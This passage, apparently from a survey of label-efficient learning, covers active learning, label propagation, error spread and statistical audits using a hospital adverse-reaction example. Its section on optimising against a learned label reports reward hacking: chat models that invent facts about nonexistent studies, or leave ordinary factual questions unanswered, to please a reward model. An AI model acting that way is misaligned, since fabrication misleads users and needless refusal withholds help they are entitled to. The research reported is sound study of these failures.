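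A bad rule can do much worse than random choice. Zhu, Ma and colleagues also trained networks to outline organs in scans. One rule, which selects images near the border between two clusters, picked many slices that showed little or none of the organ. On the spleen, with one family of representations, it scored 34.6 on a 100-point measure of overlap, compared with 61.6 for random choice.

Much of the research also simplifies the problem by assuming that someone can supply equal numbers of labelled examples from each class. Burr, Hoffmann and Scherp (2025), in *Active Few-Shot Learning for Vertex Classification Starting from an Unlabeled Dataset*, dropped that assumption on five networks of linked papers and posts, and had a simulated annotator label cases drawn from clusters. They also spread the labels along the links, much as in label spreading. A standard graph network lost 9% of its performance,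 while a model that assigns each case to the class with the nearest average representation lost 1%. The second model also did better throughout when there were fewer than 20 labels per class, so with 15 reactions the hospital might do well to stick to simple averages, however it chooses the notes.

### Hierarchical sampling

Uncertainty sampling has a flaw that more labels don't cure. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, illustrate it with cases on a line and a classifier that may only choose a cut-off, calling everything to the right positive. From left to right there are four groups:

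1. 45% of the cases, all negative
2. 5%, all positive
3. 5%, negative in the left half and positive in the right half
4. 45%, all positive

A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two big groups, so the first cut-off lands in the middle, in the third group. The software then selects only cases near the cut-off for the expert to label. It never selects any from the second group, which it classifies as negative with high confidence. Even with unlimited labels, it ends with an error of 5%, while a cut-off to the left of the second group would have an error of 2.5%.

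Their remedy is to sample at random within clusters. For the hospital it would work like this:

1. Build a tree of clusters from the representations, with all 10,000 notes at the top and single notes at the bottom.
2. Start with the top cluster. The specialist labels a few random notes from it, and the software updates the count of reactions in every cluster that contains them.
3. When the counts show that a cluster is mixed and its branches are purer, replace it with the branches.
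4. Draw more of the next notes from clusters that are large and still look mixed, and few from those that look pure.
5. When the budget runs out, give every note the majority label of its cluster.

The software splits a cluster only once it has an acceptable label for that cluster, to avoid splitting based on just one or two notes. With two possible labels and Dasgupta and Hsu's settings, a label is acceptable when the lower end of the confidence interval for its share of the cluster is above one third.

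Suppose the tree can be cut into *m* clusters such that giving every note its cluster's majority label would mislabel a share ε of all notes. For any tolerance η at least as large as ε, the error of the final labels is then at most 3ε + η with high probability, after the expert provides a number of labels proportional to *m*/η, up to a logarithmic factor. Nobody needs to know *m* or where to cut the tree. The number of labels depends on how many clusters are needed and hardly at all on the number of notes. This guarantee is proved for the version of the method that samples clusters in proportion to their size.

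The guarantee is weak for rare reactions. Labelling every note "no reaction" gives only 5% error, so a useful bound has to be well below that. With ε and η both at 1%, the bound is 4%, and if the tree needs 20 clusters, *m*/η is 2,000 before any constants. The method also counts a missed reaction as one error among 10,000, so it treats a big cluster with 3% reactions as nearly pure, selects few more of its notes for the expert to label, and labels the cluster negative. A hospital that wants to find reactions would have to give missed reactions more weight.

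Sending more questions to mixed clusters can also waste them. In an example from Dasgupta and Hsu, half of the cases lie in a cluster with 5% minority labels and half in one with 50%, so the second gets ten times as many questions. If the second cluster can't be split into purer ones, perhaps because the notes don't contain enough information to decide, the extra questions achieve nothing. Random sampling would then do better, because it would send more questions to the first cluster, where further splitting might remove all the errors.

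### Which preference comparisons to send to people

Developers who train language models on human preferences choose pairs of responses to label instead of single cases. The usual model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response a reward *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers the first of two responses at *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))). The information that one comparison provides about the difference in reward is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.0475 when 95% of people would agree. Near-ties are therefore about five times as informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection rule on this idea and selects near-ties for labeling.

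In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the opposite works better for fine-tuning. They collected responses from 30 language models to about 60,000 prompts, used various rules to choose one pair of responses per prompt, and had a large language model judge each pair. They used the pairs to fine-tune a model with DPO, and separately to train a *reward model*, which predicts how good a response is. The table shows the gain over the starting model, in percentage points. They treat differences below 0.8 points for fine-tuning and 2 points for reward models as noise.

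| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that both look good (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that looks good, one that looks bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's response over a small one's, unjudged (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

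Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two rules that select for large gaps gave a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. For the reward model, the rules reduced the number of pairs needed by much less. Pairs of similar quality work poorly for DPO because the choice of winner is nearly random, and DPO performs badly with wrong labels.

The last row gives a reason to doubt that experts should judge only lopsided pairs. Assuming that a large model's response beats a small one's, with no judgments at all, produced the best fine-tuned model, though it did badly with two other training methods. If nobody needs to judge a pair to know the winner, an expert's label on it adds little. The experiment also used no human labels, so it can't show how these rules would work for a specialist whose standards differ from a language model's.

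*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selected pairs gave no better win rates than random pairs, and selection made each round take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with DPO, collecting new pairs from the model during training. Their rule chose the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. One likely reason their result differs from that of Melikidze and colleagues is that all the responses came from the same model, so there were no large gaps to find. However, when they trained a two-billion-parameter model to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities, while runs with selected pairs didn't. They tested only one selection rule, again with models as judges.

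A mixed approach seems more sensible when experts are scarce. *CoAct* (2026) combines active learning and propagation by sending some pairs to a human or other trusted judge and letting the model label others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods that also choose the annotator, together with the comparison. The hospital could send doubtful cases of liver injury to the specialist and obvious rashes to a nurse.

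### Obstacles in practice

**Labels chosen for one model may work poorly for another.** Zhu, Ma and colleagues always used one model to choose images and trained a different one on them, and the results depended heavily on the model used to choose. On the spleen task, with the same network trained each time, the core-set rule scored 68.3 with one family of representations, 59.8 with another and 47.9 with a third, against 61.6 for random choice. Expert labels usually outlast the model that helped choose them, so a hospital that expects to change models has a reason to randomly choose a good share of the images its experts label.

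**Selected cases are often harder.** Notes that a classifier is uncertain about will often be ambiguous to the specialist too, so she will read them more slowly and make more mistakes. If a random note takes her three minutes and an uncertain one takes five, she can label 300 random notes in 15 hours but only 180 uncertain ones. To break even, each uncertain note must be worth about 1.7 random ones. Most comparisons of selection rules measure effort in labels rather than hours.

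Repeated rounds also take time, as *SUGFW+* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out. The specialist has to wait for retraining or come back another day. Larger batches reduce the waiting, but the 50 most uncertain notes may all present much the same problem, which is one reason to combine uncertainty with coverage.

One rule is to stop labeling when another round of labels hardly changes the predictions on the pool. This needs no extra labels, but the cut-off in Dasgupta and Hsu's example would pass the test while still missing the whole second group.

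A safer rule is to hold back a random sample of the expert's labels and stop labeling when accuracy on that sample levels off. This is difficult when positives are rare. If the hospital holds back 60 of its 300 labels, it can expect three reactions among them, and recall on three reactions can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

When the specialist reads notes in order of score, as lawyers often do when searching documents for a lawsuit, a long run without a reaction is not enough reason to stop. It shows only that the model's scores are no longer leading her to reactions. To learn what remains, she has to read a random sample of the unread notes. Even if she found no reactions in 100 of them, reactions could still appear in 3% of the rest, or nearly 300 notes.

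## How do errors spread along with the labels?

Suppose a propagation rule labels all 10,000 hospital notes with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It finds 400 of the 500 reactions, misses 100, and wrongly marks 190 of the 9,500 notes without a reaction. Its precision is therefore 68% (400 of 590). Almost a third of the notes it marks have no reaction, yet its overall error rate is only 2.9% (290 of 10,000 labels).

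### Scattered and concentrated misses

Recall, precision and overall error are the same whichever 100 reactions the rule misses. Suppose a new blood thinner caused 100 of the 500 reactions, all of them bleeding. If the misses are scattered across all 500, the rule still finds about 80 of the blood thinner's 100 reactions, and the drug stands out. If the rule misses all 100 of them, the labels make the drug look safe.

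The difference also affects a classifier trained on these labels. Take a group of similar notes in which a share *p* record a reaction. With scattered errors, the rule marks a share 0.8*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) of them. A classifier with a cut-off at one half marks the group if that share is above 50%, which happens when *p* is above about 62%. This is a bit too strict, but the classifier still marks groups in which a clear majority of notes record a reaction. For bleeding on the blood thinner, the rule marks no notes whatever *p* is, and more training data only makes the classifier more confident in the mistake.

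Real labelling errors are often concentrated in groups of similar items. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) had a language model sort documents such as research papers by topic. In one collection, its accuracy on database papers averaged 64.7%, but ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of similar papers to 21.6% in another. Their method estimates reliability without correct labels by checking how often a paper's label matches those of its neighbours. This works when errors are scattered within a cluster, but it can't reveal a cluster in which nearly every label is wrong in the same way, as with the blood thinner.

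### Where the errors come from

How far a wrong expert label spreads depends on the rule used to extend the labels. Nearest-neighbour assignment copies each of the specialist's 300 labels, right or wrong, to about 32 pool notes on average. A feature direction averages over many notes, so a single mistake has less effect. If one of her 15 reaction notes did not record a reaction, the AUC of the simplified probe described earlier would fall only from 84% to 83%. With five such notes, it would fall to 75%.

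Averaging helps only with random errors. If the specialist never counts mild rashes as reactions, the rule will leave them out across the whole pool. Her colleagues might disagree, but the propagated labels would not show that disagreement.

In experiments with random label errors, performance declines gradually. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) describes teaching an image model a revised definition of a concept from a few new labels. With 30% of those labels corrupted, the score of a standard fine-tuning method fell from 84.2 to 76.9. A method that also used a description of the new definition fell from 91.1 to 85.9. A specialist's written criteria might give similar protection, though probably not against errors in the criteria themselves.

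In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) studied systems that either classify an image or pass it to a human expert. Such a system has to predict which images each expert will get right. They propagated these predictions from 100 labels per expert to the rest of the CIFAR-10 collection. The resulting system was 89% accurate, compared with 76% for its classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone. Its accuracy was close to that achieved with complete expert labels.

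But the experts were simulations that always got eight of the ten classes right and the other two wrong. The result is therefore little guide to how errors spread from a real specialist whose accuracy varies, for example with fatigue. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent labels in such a small seed set could do disproportionate harm, though they did not measure this.

Even perfect labels can't fix a representation that merges cases the expert would separate. For example, 40 notes might have nearly identical representations even though 30 describe a rash caused by a drug and 10 a rash caused by a virus. A rule that gives them all the same label will get at least 10 wrong. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) found a similar problem in food photographs, which a general image model grouped partly by superficial resemblance. A model trained with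 labels on 10% of the photographs separated the dishes much better. Poor grouping can be especially harmful to labels for rare classes.

A feature direction may instead follow a shortcut, as the horse classifier did when it relied on a copyright tag. If most of the 15 reaction notes mention a referral to the allergy clinic, the direction may track referrals and miss reactions that nobody referred. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Classifiers for collapsed lungs have similarly relied on the chest drains used to treat the condition.

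Some regions of the pool may have no seed case. A kind of reaction recorded in 50 of the 10,000 notes has a 22% chance of being absent from 300 random ones, and a kind recorded in only 10 notes has a 74% chance. A graph can reveal such a gap if no chain of links connects the region to a seed note, but a direction gives every note a score and so doesn't reveal it.

The pool can also change after the specialist has finished. If the hospital applies the same rule to a clinic where only 1% of notes record a reaction, precision drops from 68% to 29%, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. New drugs and note templates may change those rates. And if the hospital decides to start counting "possible" reactions, some seed labels that were correct when the specialist made them become wrong.

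### Errors inherited from the labelling model

Developers often use one model's labels to train another. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) measured how many errors the second model shares with the first. Their task was named entity recognition, or finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as people or chemicals. They had large language models label the training texts, trained a smaller model on those labels, and tested it against correct labels. The table gives F1 scores.

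| Collection | Language model asked directly | Small model, trained on language model's labels | Small model, trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (4 types) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (4 types) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small model scored within about three points of the language model, and correct labels would have raised its score by 9 to 17 points. Of the names it missed in the test texts, 79% were in places where the language model had also made an error. The share was 81% for partial matches, where the small model found only part of a name or included too much text. It was lower for invented names (63%) and names given the wrong type (55%).

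Some of this overlap would occur even if no errors were inherited, because obscure chemical names are hard for both models. But the gap between the last two columns shows that the wrong labels caused many errors. Missed names are among the errors that overlap most, which is worrying for a hospital looking for rare reactions.

In another test, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct labels to find every wrong label and leave it out of training. The small model then did almost as well as one trained on fully correct labels, so it would nearly be enough to know which labels are wrong without knowing the right ones. But wrong labels are hard to identify from the labels and the model alone. The team's practical method, which ignores suspicious labels of one type at a time, raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.0 points when they chose the best version for each collection. Treating all suspicious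 labels alike often gave worse results than ordinary training.

### Training on one's own labels

Self-training can strengthen a model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier places notes on a line, with ordinary notes averaging 0 and rash notes averaging 10, and puts its cut-off halfway, at 5. The seed set contains no bleeding notes, and most bleeding notes in the pool lie at 4, so the classifier labels them "no reaction".

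The classifier then retrains on its own labels. If bleeding notes make up a quarter of the training notes labelled "no reaction", the average for that label rises from 0 to 1 and the cut-off moves to 5.5. The bleeding notes were 1 below the cut-off and are now 1.5 below it, so the classifier is more confident in the same mistake. It also now mislabels a bleeding note at 5.2, which it had labelled correctly before.

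Keeping only confident predictions doesn't prevent this, because the wrong predictions become confident. Detecting a wrong label and replacing it with the model's suggestion isn't enough either. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) found that, in networks trained on partly wrong labels, the deeper layers represent a mislabelled case as more like its wrong class. The model's suggestion comes from those same layers, so it needs separate evidence to support it.

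Thapaliya and colleagues let a model overwrite a label only when enough of the case's labelled neighbours supported the change. Even so, only 56.8% of the changes produced the correct label, though the changes improved the labels overall in nine of ten settings.

### When a student corrects its teacher

A model trained on flawed labels can also be more accurate than the labels. Suppose 10 rash notes with the wrong label sit among 50 very similar rash notes with the right one. A classifier that gives similar notes the same label can't reproduce the 10 errors without getting the other 50 wrong, so it fits the training labels better by labeling all 60 correctly.

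Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this into a guarantee. Their condition, called *expansion*, is that any small group of cases in a class has many close neighbours in the same class. More exactly, the group and its neighbours together must be at least *c* times as large as the group alone. When the wrongly labelled cases are a small part of the class, many of these neighbours must have correct labels. If training also pushes the student model to treat close neighbours alike, then

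student's error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × teacher's error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

Here the teacher is whatever produced the labels, and μ is the share of cases so close to the boundary that a small change could put them in another class. The guarantee holds only if *c* is above 3 and fewer than a third of the cases in each class have wrong labels.

The hospital's rule mislabels 20% of reactions, so the theorem allows a *c* of at most 5. The tightest bound it then gives on the student's error is half of the rule's 2.9%, plus 2.5μ. This is below the rule's own error only if μ is under 0.58%, or 58 notes in 10,000. Near-identical pairs such as "rash on amoxicillin" and "no rash on amoxicillin" could easily account for that many notes.

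Expansion also explains why concentrated misses are much worse than scattered ones. If the notes about bleeding on the blood thinner resemble only each other, their neighbours all have the same wrong label. The student can then reproduce the error without getting any correctly labelled note wrong.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) relaxed the requirement that the student treat all close neighbours alike and tested the idea on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contained "horrible" more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%, but on positive reviews the rule was wrong 33% of the time and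 the student 35%. As the theory would predict, the measured expansion was also much weaker for positive reviews (0.50 against 0.85, on a scale slightly different from *c*).

The student also did fairly well on reviews the rule left unlabelled, with errors of 16% and 29%. A student can therefore still be useful in a region without labels if the representation connects that region to labelled ones. But a student that could only count words might put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then copy the rule exactly and have no basis for classifying the reviews the rule left unlabelled.

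Lang and colleagues needed correct labels to measure expansion, so a hospital couldn't use its unlabelled notes to check whether the condition holds. Assuming that it holds is risky, because in the entity recognition results the students were about as good as their teachers or slightly worse.

### Optimising against a propagated label

These errors all concern a fixed collection of notes. A different problem arises when developers use a learned label as a training target for a model that produces new text. Suppose the hospital trains a model to write discharge summaries and rewards it when a probe predicts that the specialist would approve. The probe may be right about 97% of ordinary summaries. But training changes the summaries to raise the probe's score, and the model can raise it by writing the kinds of summary that the probe overrates.

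*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of 0.4, but the reward scores it highest. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks useful on ordinary cases.

If a developer draws 10 outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.81. With 100 draws and the same reward function, the bad output appears at least once 87% of the time, and average acceptability falls to 0.47.

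*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks outputs correctly. Errors do damage when they favour some outputs over others. The damage also depends on the training method, such as DPO or IPO.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the effect in small chat models. They trained two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and each picked the better of two responses 79.8% of the time. They then trained chat models to maximise one reward or the other, and used two larger reward models as the standard of true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. Quality levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

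The two reward models were equally accurate but led to nearly opposite faults. The Qwen reward model rewarded confident details, and chat models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95% before this training. The Llama reward model rewarded signs of diligence, and chat models trained on it invented such facts in only 17–30% of tests. But they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The standard of quality here came from a pair of models, though separate judge models agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

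Developers can partly predict such faults. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much a reward model rewards features such as headings and lists. For each feature *f*, they forecast the change in its average amount after training as κ Cov(*f*, Δ*r*), where Δ*r* is the change in a response's reward, Cov is the covariance among responses to the same prompt, and κ is a constant fitted to the results. If responses with more list items gain more reward than other responses to the same prompt, the formula predicts that training will produce more lists, whether or not they help the reader.

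These forecasts accounted for 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 training steps. The gap between reward and quality was harder to forecast. A similar forecast ranked the alterations almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, but their order had reversed by step 200.

Human judgments on the model's new outputs can slow the divergence, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each further round of retraining the reward model helps less. In the experiments with the Qwen and Llama reward models, random checks against the larger models during training also helped. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, but frequent checks are harder to arrange if a specialist has to do them.

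## How can the errors be measured and bounded?

The hospital rule from the last section marked 590 of 10,000 notes, 400 of them correctly, and missed 100 reactions. A real hospital wouldn't know the last two figures. To estimate them, it needs the specialist to label a random audit sample without seeing the rule's labels.

Her 300 seed notes can't serve as this sample, because the hospital built the rule from them. Nearest-neighbour assignment gives every seed note its existing label, so it scores 100% on the seed set however badly it does on other notes. A probe with 4,000 weights can also fit 300 labels perfectly. If an algorithm chose the seed notes, they are also unrepresentative. The hospital should therefore draw new notes only after it has settled on a rule and a cut-off. If it then changes the rule in response to the audit, the audit notes have become seed notes, and it needs new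 ones to test the revised rule.

An option that needs fewer labels is to divide the seed notes into five parts, build the rule from four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Every label is then used for both building and testing. But this measures the errors of rules built from 240 notes, not those of the final rule built from all the seed notes, and it works only if the seed notes were drawn at random.

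A random audit of 300 notes would contain about nine errors, which would put the overall error rate between 1.4% and 5.6% at 95% confidence. The audit would measure recall much less precisely, because only about 15 of the 300 notes record a reaction. If the rule found 12 of them, its recall could be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

### The elusion test

All the missed reactions are among the 9,410 notes that the rule marked negative, so the specialist can look for them there. Lawyers who search documents for a lawsuit call this check an *elusion test*. Suppose she reads a random sample of 300 of these notes and finds three reactions. The best estimate is that 1% of the 9,410 notes, or about 94, contain missed reactions. The 95% confidence interval is about 19 to 272 notes.

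If the hospital has also confirmed the 400 correct marks, perhaps because someone reads all 590 marked notes anyway, recall lies between 60% (400 of 672) and 95% (400 of 419). That range is wide, and reading the 300 notes takes 15 hours at three minutes each. If she read 1,200 notes and found 12 reactions, the range would narrow to 71–89%, but the reading would take 60 hours. If she found no reactions in 300 notes, the pile could still contain about 94, and recall could be as low as 81%.

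### Weighting by sampling probability

The specialist can do better by reading a larger share of some parts of the pile than of others, if she weights each note by the inverse of its probability of selection, as in Ma and Candès's method. Survey statisticians have used this correction since a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

For example, 70 of the 100 missed reactions might be among the 1,000 notes just below the rule's cut-off, and the other 30 among the remaining 8,410. She reads 100 notes from near the cut-off and 200 from the rest. Each missed reaction she finds near the cut-off counts as 10, and each one from the rest counts as 42. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is then 44, compared with 56 for 300 notes drawn evenly from the whole pile. An even draw would need about 490 notes to get the same precision.

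Spending nearly all the reading on the notes near the cut-off, where most of the misses are, would make the estimate worse, because a single reaction found in the thinly sampled part would then represent hundreds of notes. If some notes had no chance of selection, no weighting could correct for leaving them out.

### Probably approximately correct labelling

An audit measures errors after the fact. A hospital might prefer to decide in advance how many errors it can tolerate and have the specialist label as many notes as that requires. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, give a procedure for this. The user picks a tolerated error ε and a risk α, and with probability at least 1 − α the finished labels satisfy

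(1/*n*) Σ 1{*Y*ᵢ ≠ *Ỹ*ᵢ} ≤ ε

where *Y*ᵢ is the label the expert would give case *i* and *Ỹ*ᵢ is the label it ends up with. The procedure has five steps:

1. A model gives every case a label and an uncertainty score.
2. The expert labels a random sample of cases. Cases may have different chances of selection, in which case the errors are weighted as above.
3. For every possible threshold *u*, software estimates *L*(*u*), the share of all cases that have an uncertainty of *u* or less and a wrong label from the model. It also computes an upper limit on *L*(*u*) that holds with probability 1 − α.
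4. The threshold *û* is the lowest uncertainty at which this upper limit exceeds ε.
5. The expert labels every case with an uncertainty of *û* or more. The rest keep the model's labels.

There may be thousands of possible thresholds, each with its own upper limit and a 5% risk that the limit is wrong. The limits don't have to be widened to allow for so many tests, as they normally would, because *L*(*u*) never falls as *u* rises. Every threshold below the critical one, the lowest at which *L* exceeds ε, is therefore safe. The procedure can overshoot only if the upper limit at the critical threshold is too low, which happens with probability at most α. Mistakes in the other limits may waste expert labels, but they don't affect the guarantee.

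The guarantee holds for any model, though the expert has to label more cases if the model's uncertainty scores are useless. It covers only the collection from which the audit sample came, so next year's notes would need a new audit.

Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on collections that already had expert labels, with ε and α both at 5%. GPT-4o labelled the texts and an image classifier labelled the photographs. The table compares the procedure with a fixed rule under which experts label every case whose uncertainty is 10% or more. All figures are percentages, and "saved" is the share of cases that experts did not have to label.

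| Collection | Wrong, model alone | Saved, with guarantee | Saved, fixed rule | Wrong, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of articles | 37.7 | 13.8 | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation in headlines | 18.6 | 18.1 | 50.4 | 7.1 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 21.7 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 3.2 |

The savings ranged from 14% to 60%, so experts still labelled between 40% and 86% of the cases. The fixed rule did slightly better on two collections but exceeded the 5% limit on the other two, and nobody could have known beforehand on which collections it would fail.

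The saving on political articles rose to about 42% when GPT-4o was used together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which alone saved only 8%. A small trained model, the router, chose which of the two would label each article. Candès and colleagues trained the router to reduce the number of expert labels needed, rather than simply to pick the model more likely to be right, because a model that is always right but always unsure would send every article to an expert. The router also learned new uncertainty scores, which may account for part of the gain. Training it required a further set of articles with expert labels.

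The method also works for measurements. For protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, the error is a squared distance from the structure found by experiment. Two experiments on the same protein typically differ by about 0.36 on this scale. Keeping the average error near that level still required experiments on 80% of the proteins.

### What a 5% guarantee allows

The hospital's rule mislabels 2.9% of notes, so its labels satisfy a guarantee of at most 5% errors. If an audit of 600 random notes found 17 errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 4%, and the procedure would require no further expert labels. But the rule misses a fifth of all reactions. Labelling every note negative would also satisfy the guarantee, because at most 5% of notes record a reaction.

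Candès and colleagues let the user choose what counts as an error, so the hospital could count only missed reactions. To find 90% of the 500 reactions, it can miss at most 50, which is 0.5% of all notes. But showing that the miss rate is below 0.5% requires about 600 random notes with no misses, or about 950 with one. If the audit were smaller and drawn evenly from all notes, the upper limit on the miss rate would be above 0.5% at every threshold, so the procedure would send all 10,000 notes to the specialist.

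### Calibration by cluster

Uncertainty scores are often too high for some kinds of case and too low for others. In an extreme example from the same paper, a model is confident but always wrong on one group of cases and unsure but always right on another. The expert then labels the whole second group without finding any errors.

*Calibration by cluster* adjusts the scores group by group. The expert labels a small sample, and the software sorts it by cluster and by level of uncertainty. In each combination it computes

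Δ = average of (1{*Y*ᵢ ≠ *Ŷ*ᵢ} − *U*ᵢ)

where *Ŷ*ᵢ is the model's label and *U*ᵢ its uncertainty. If the model is wrong on 30% of the surgical notes for which its uncertainty averages 10%, Δ is 0.2, and the software adds 0.2 to the score of every such note. Clusters may overlap, so that a note belongs both to a ward and to an age group. The software therefore repeats the adjustments until none is larger than a set tolerance.

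For the political articles, Candès and colleagues used five clusters based on the news source's leaning and three levels of uncertainty, and the saving rose from 13.7% to 16.7%. Finer clusters would need many more labels. Even with these 15 combinations, 300 labels leave only 20 for each, and an error rate of 10% estimated from 20 notes has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points.

### Prediction-powered inference

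If the hospital wants only the share of notes that record a reaction, it can correct its estimate of that share for the rule's errors without fixing the errors in individual notes. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*.

Let *Y* be 1 if the specialist would find a reaction in a note and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be the rule's label. The average of *Y* equals the average of *f* plus the average of *Y* − *f*. The rule has labelled every note, so the hospital knows the average of *f*, which is 5.9%. It can estimate the average of *Y* − *f* from *n* audit notes:

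estimate = (average of *f* over all notes) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the audit notes)

If the rule wrongly marked six of the 300 audit notes and missed reactions in three others, the correction is (3 − 6)/300, or −1 percentage point, and the estimate is 4.9%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the rule is, because the audit notes were drawn at random and were not used to build the rule.

Only the correction is uncertain, so the variance of the estimate is Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*. (If the 10,000 notes are a sample from a larger population, the variance also includes Var(*f*)/*N*, where *N* is 10,000.) The specialist's labels alone would give a variance of Var(*Y*)/*n*. For the hospital, Var(*Y*) is 0.0475 and Var(*Y* − *f*) is 0.0289, so the 300 audit labels give the same precision as about 490 labels used alone.

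The hospital can improve on this by giving the rule's labels less than full weight. With a weight λ, the estimate becomes the average of *Y* in the audit sample plus λ times the difference between the average of *f* over all notes and its average in the audit sample. When the pool is large, the variance is

(Var(*Y*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, *f*) + λ² Var(*f*)) / *n*

This is smallest at λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*)/Var(*f*), where it equals

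Var(*Y*)(1 − ρ²) / *n*

and ρ is the correlation between the rule's labels and the specialist's. The effective number of labels is therefore *n*/(1 − ρ²), which is the rule of thumb given at the start with ρ² in place of *R*².

| Correlation ρ | Multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) | What 300 audit labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 588 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1,579 |

The hospital's rule has a correlation of 0.72 with the specialist. The best λ is 0.67, and with it the 300 audit labels give as much precision as about 626 labels would without the rule. The 95% interval for the share of reactions shrinks from about ±2.5 points to ±1.7. A larger pool can't narrow it further, because the gain in effective labels depends only on the correlation.

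This account leaves out the labels used to build the rule. With 300 labels, the hospital could use 150 as seed notes and 150 for the audit. Even if the rule were just as good with half the seed notes, the audit labels would be only as informative as a random sample of 313 labels, hardly better than using all 300 as a random sample. The rotation described earlier, called *cross-fitting* when used for an estimate like this, avoids much of this waste. Prediction-powered inference is most attractive when the model already exists and required no expert labels.

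### Regressions and chosen audits

The hospital may also want to know how reactions vary with age or drug, but uneven errors can distort such comparisons, as in the X-ray example. *Design-based supervised learning*, from a 2023 paper by Egami and colleagues, addresses this. It replaces the label of every note with

*g* + (*S*/π)(*Y* − *g*)

where *g* is a prediction of the expert's label, *S* is 1 if the expert labelled the note and 0 if not, and π is the probability that she did. The regression then uses these values. With π = 0.03, a missed reaction in the audit sample gets a value of 33, which is absurd for a single note but makes the average come out right.

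Prediction-powered inference uses the model's own output as *g*. Design-based supervised learning trains another small model to predict the expert labels from that output and whatever else is known about the case, and uses its predictions as *g*. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two methods on news sentences, hate speech and protest reports. On hate speech, using any of three language models' labels directly as *g* gave larger errors than using the human labels alone. These estimates gave the model's labels full weight, which can add more noise than it removes.

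Wang and Li reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and collection by keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its top choice. The top choice is "reaction" whether the model gives that label a probability of 55% or 99%, so keeping only the top choice discards the difference. Using the probabilities lowered the error by 3–21% with direct use and by 1–4% with the trained *g*. Estimates that used both the probabilities and the trained *g* were always more accurate than those from human labels alone, a gain equivalent to having roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times as many human labels.

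*Active statistical inference*, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, uses the same formula but lets π vary from case to case. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on similar cases, so experts see more of the cases where the model is likely to be far off. When the model is confident but wrong about a case, π is tiny, so if that case is sampled, its error counts hundreds of times. For this reason, Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with a constant probability.

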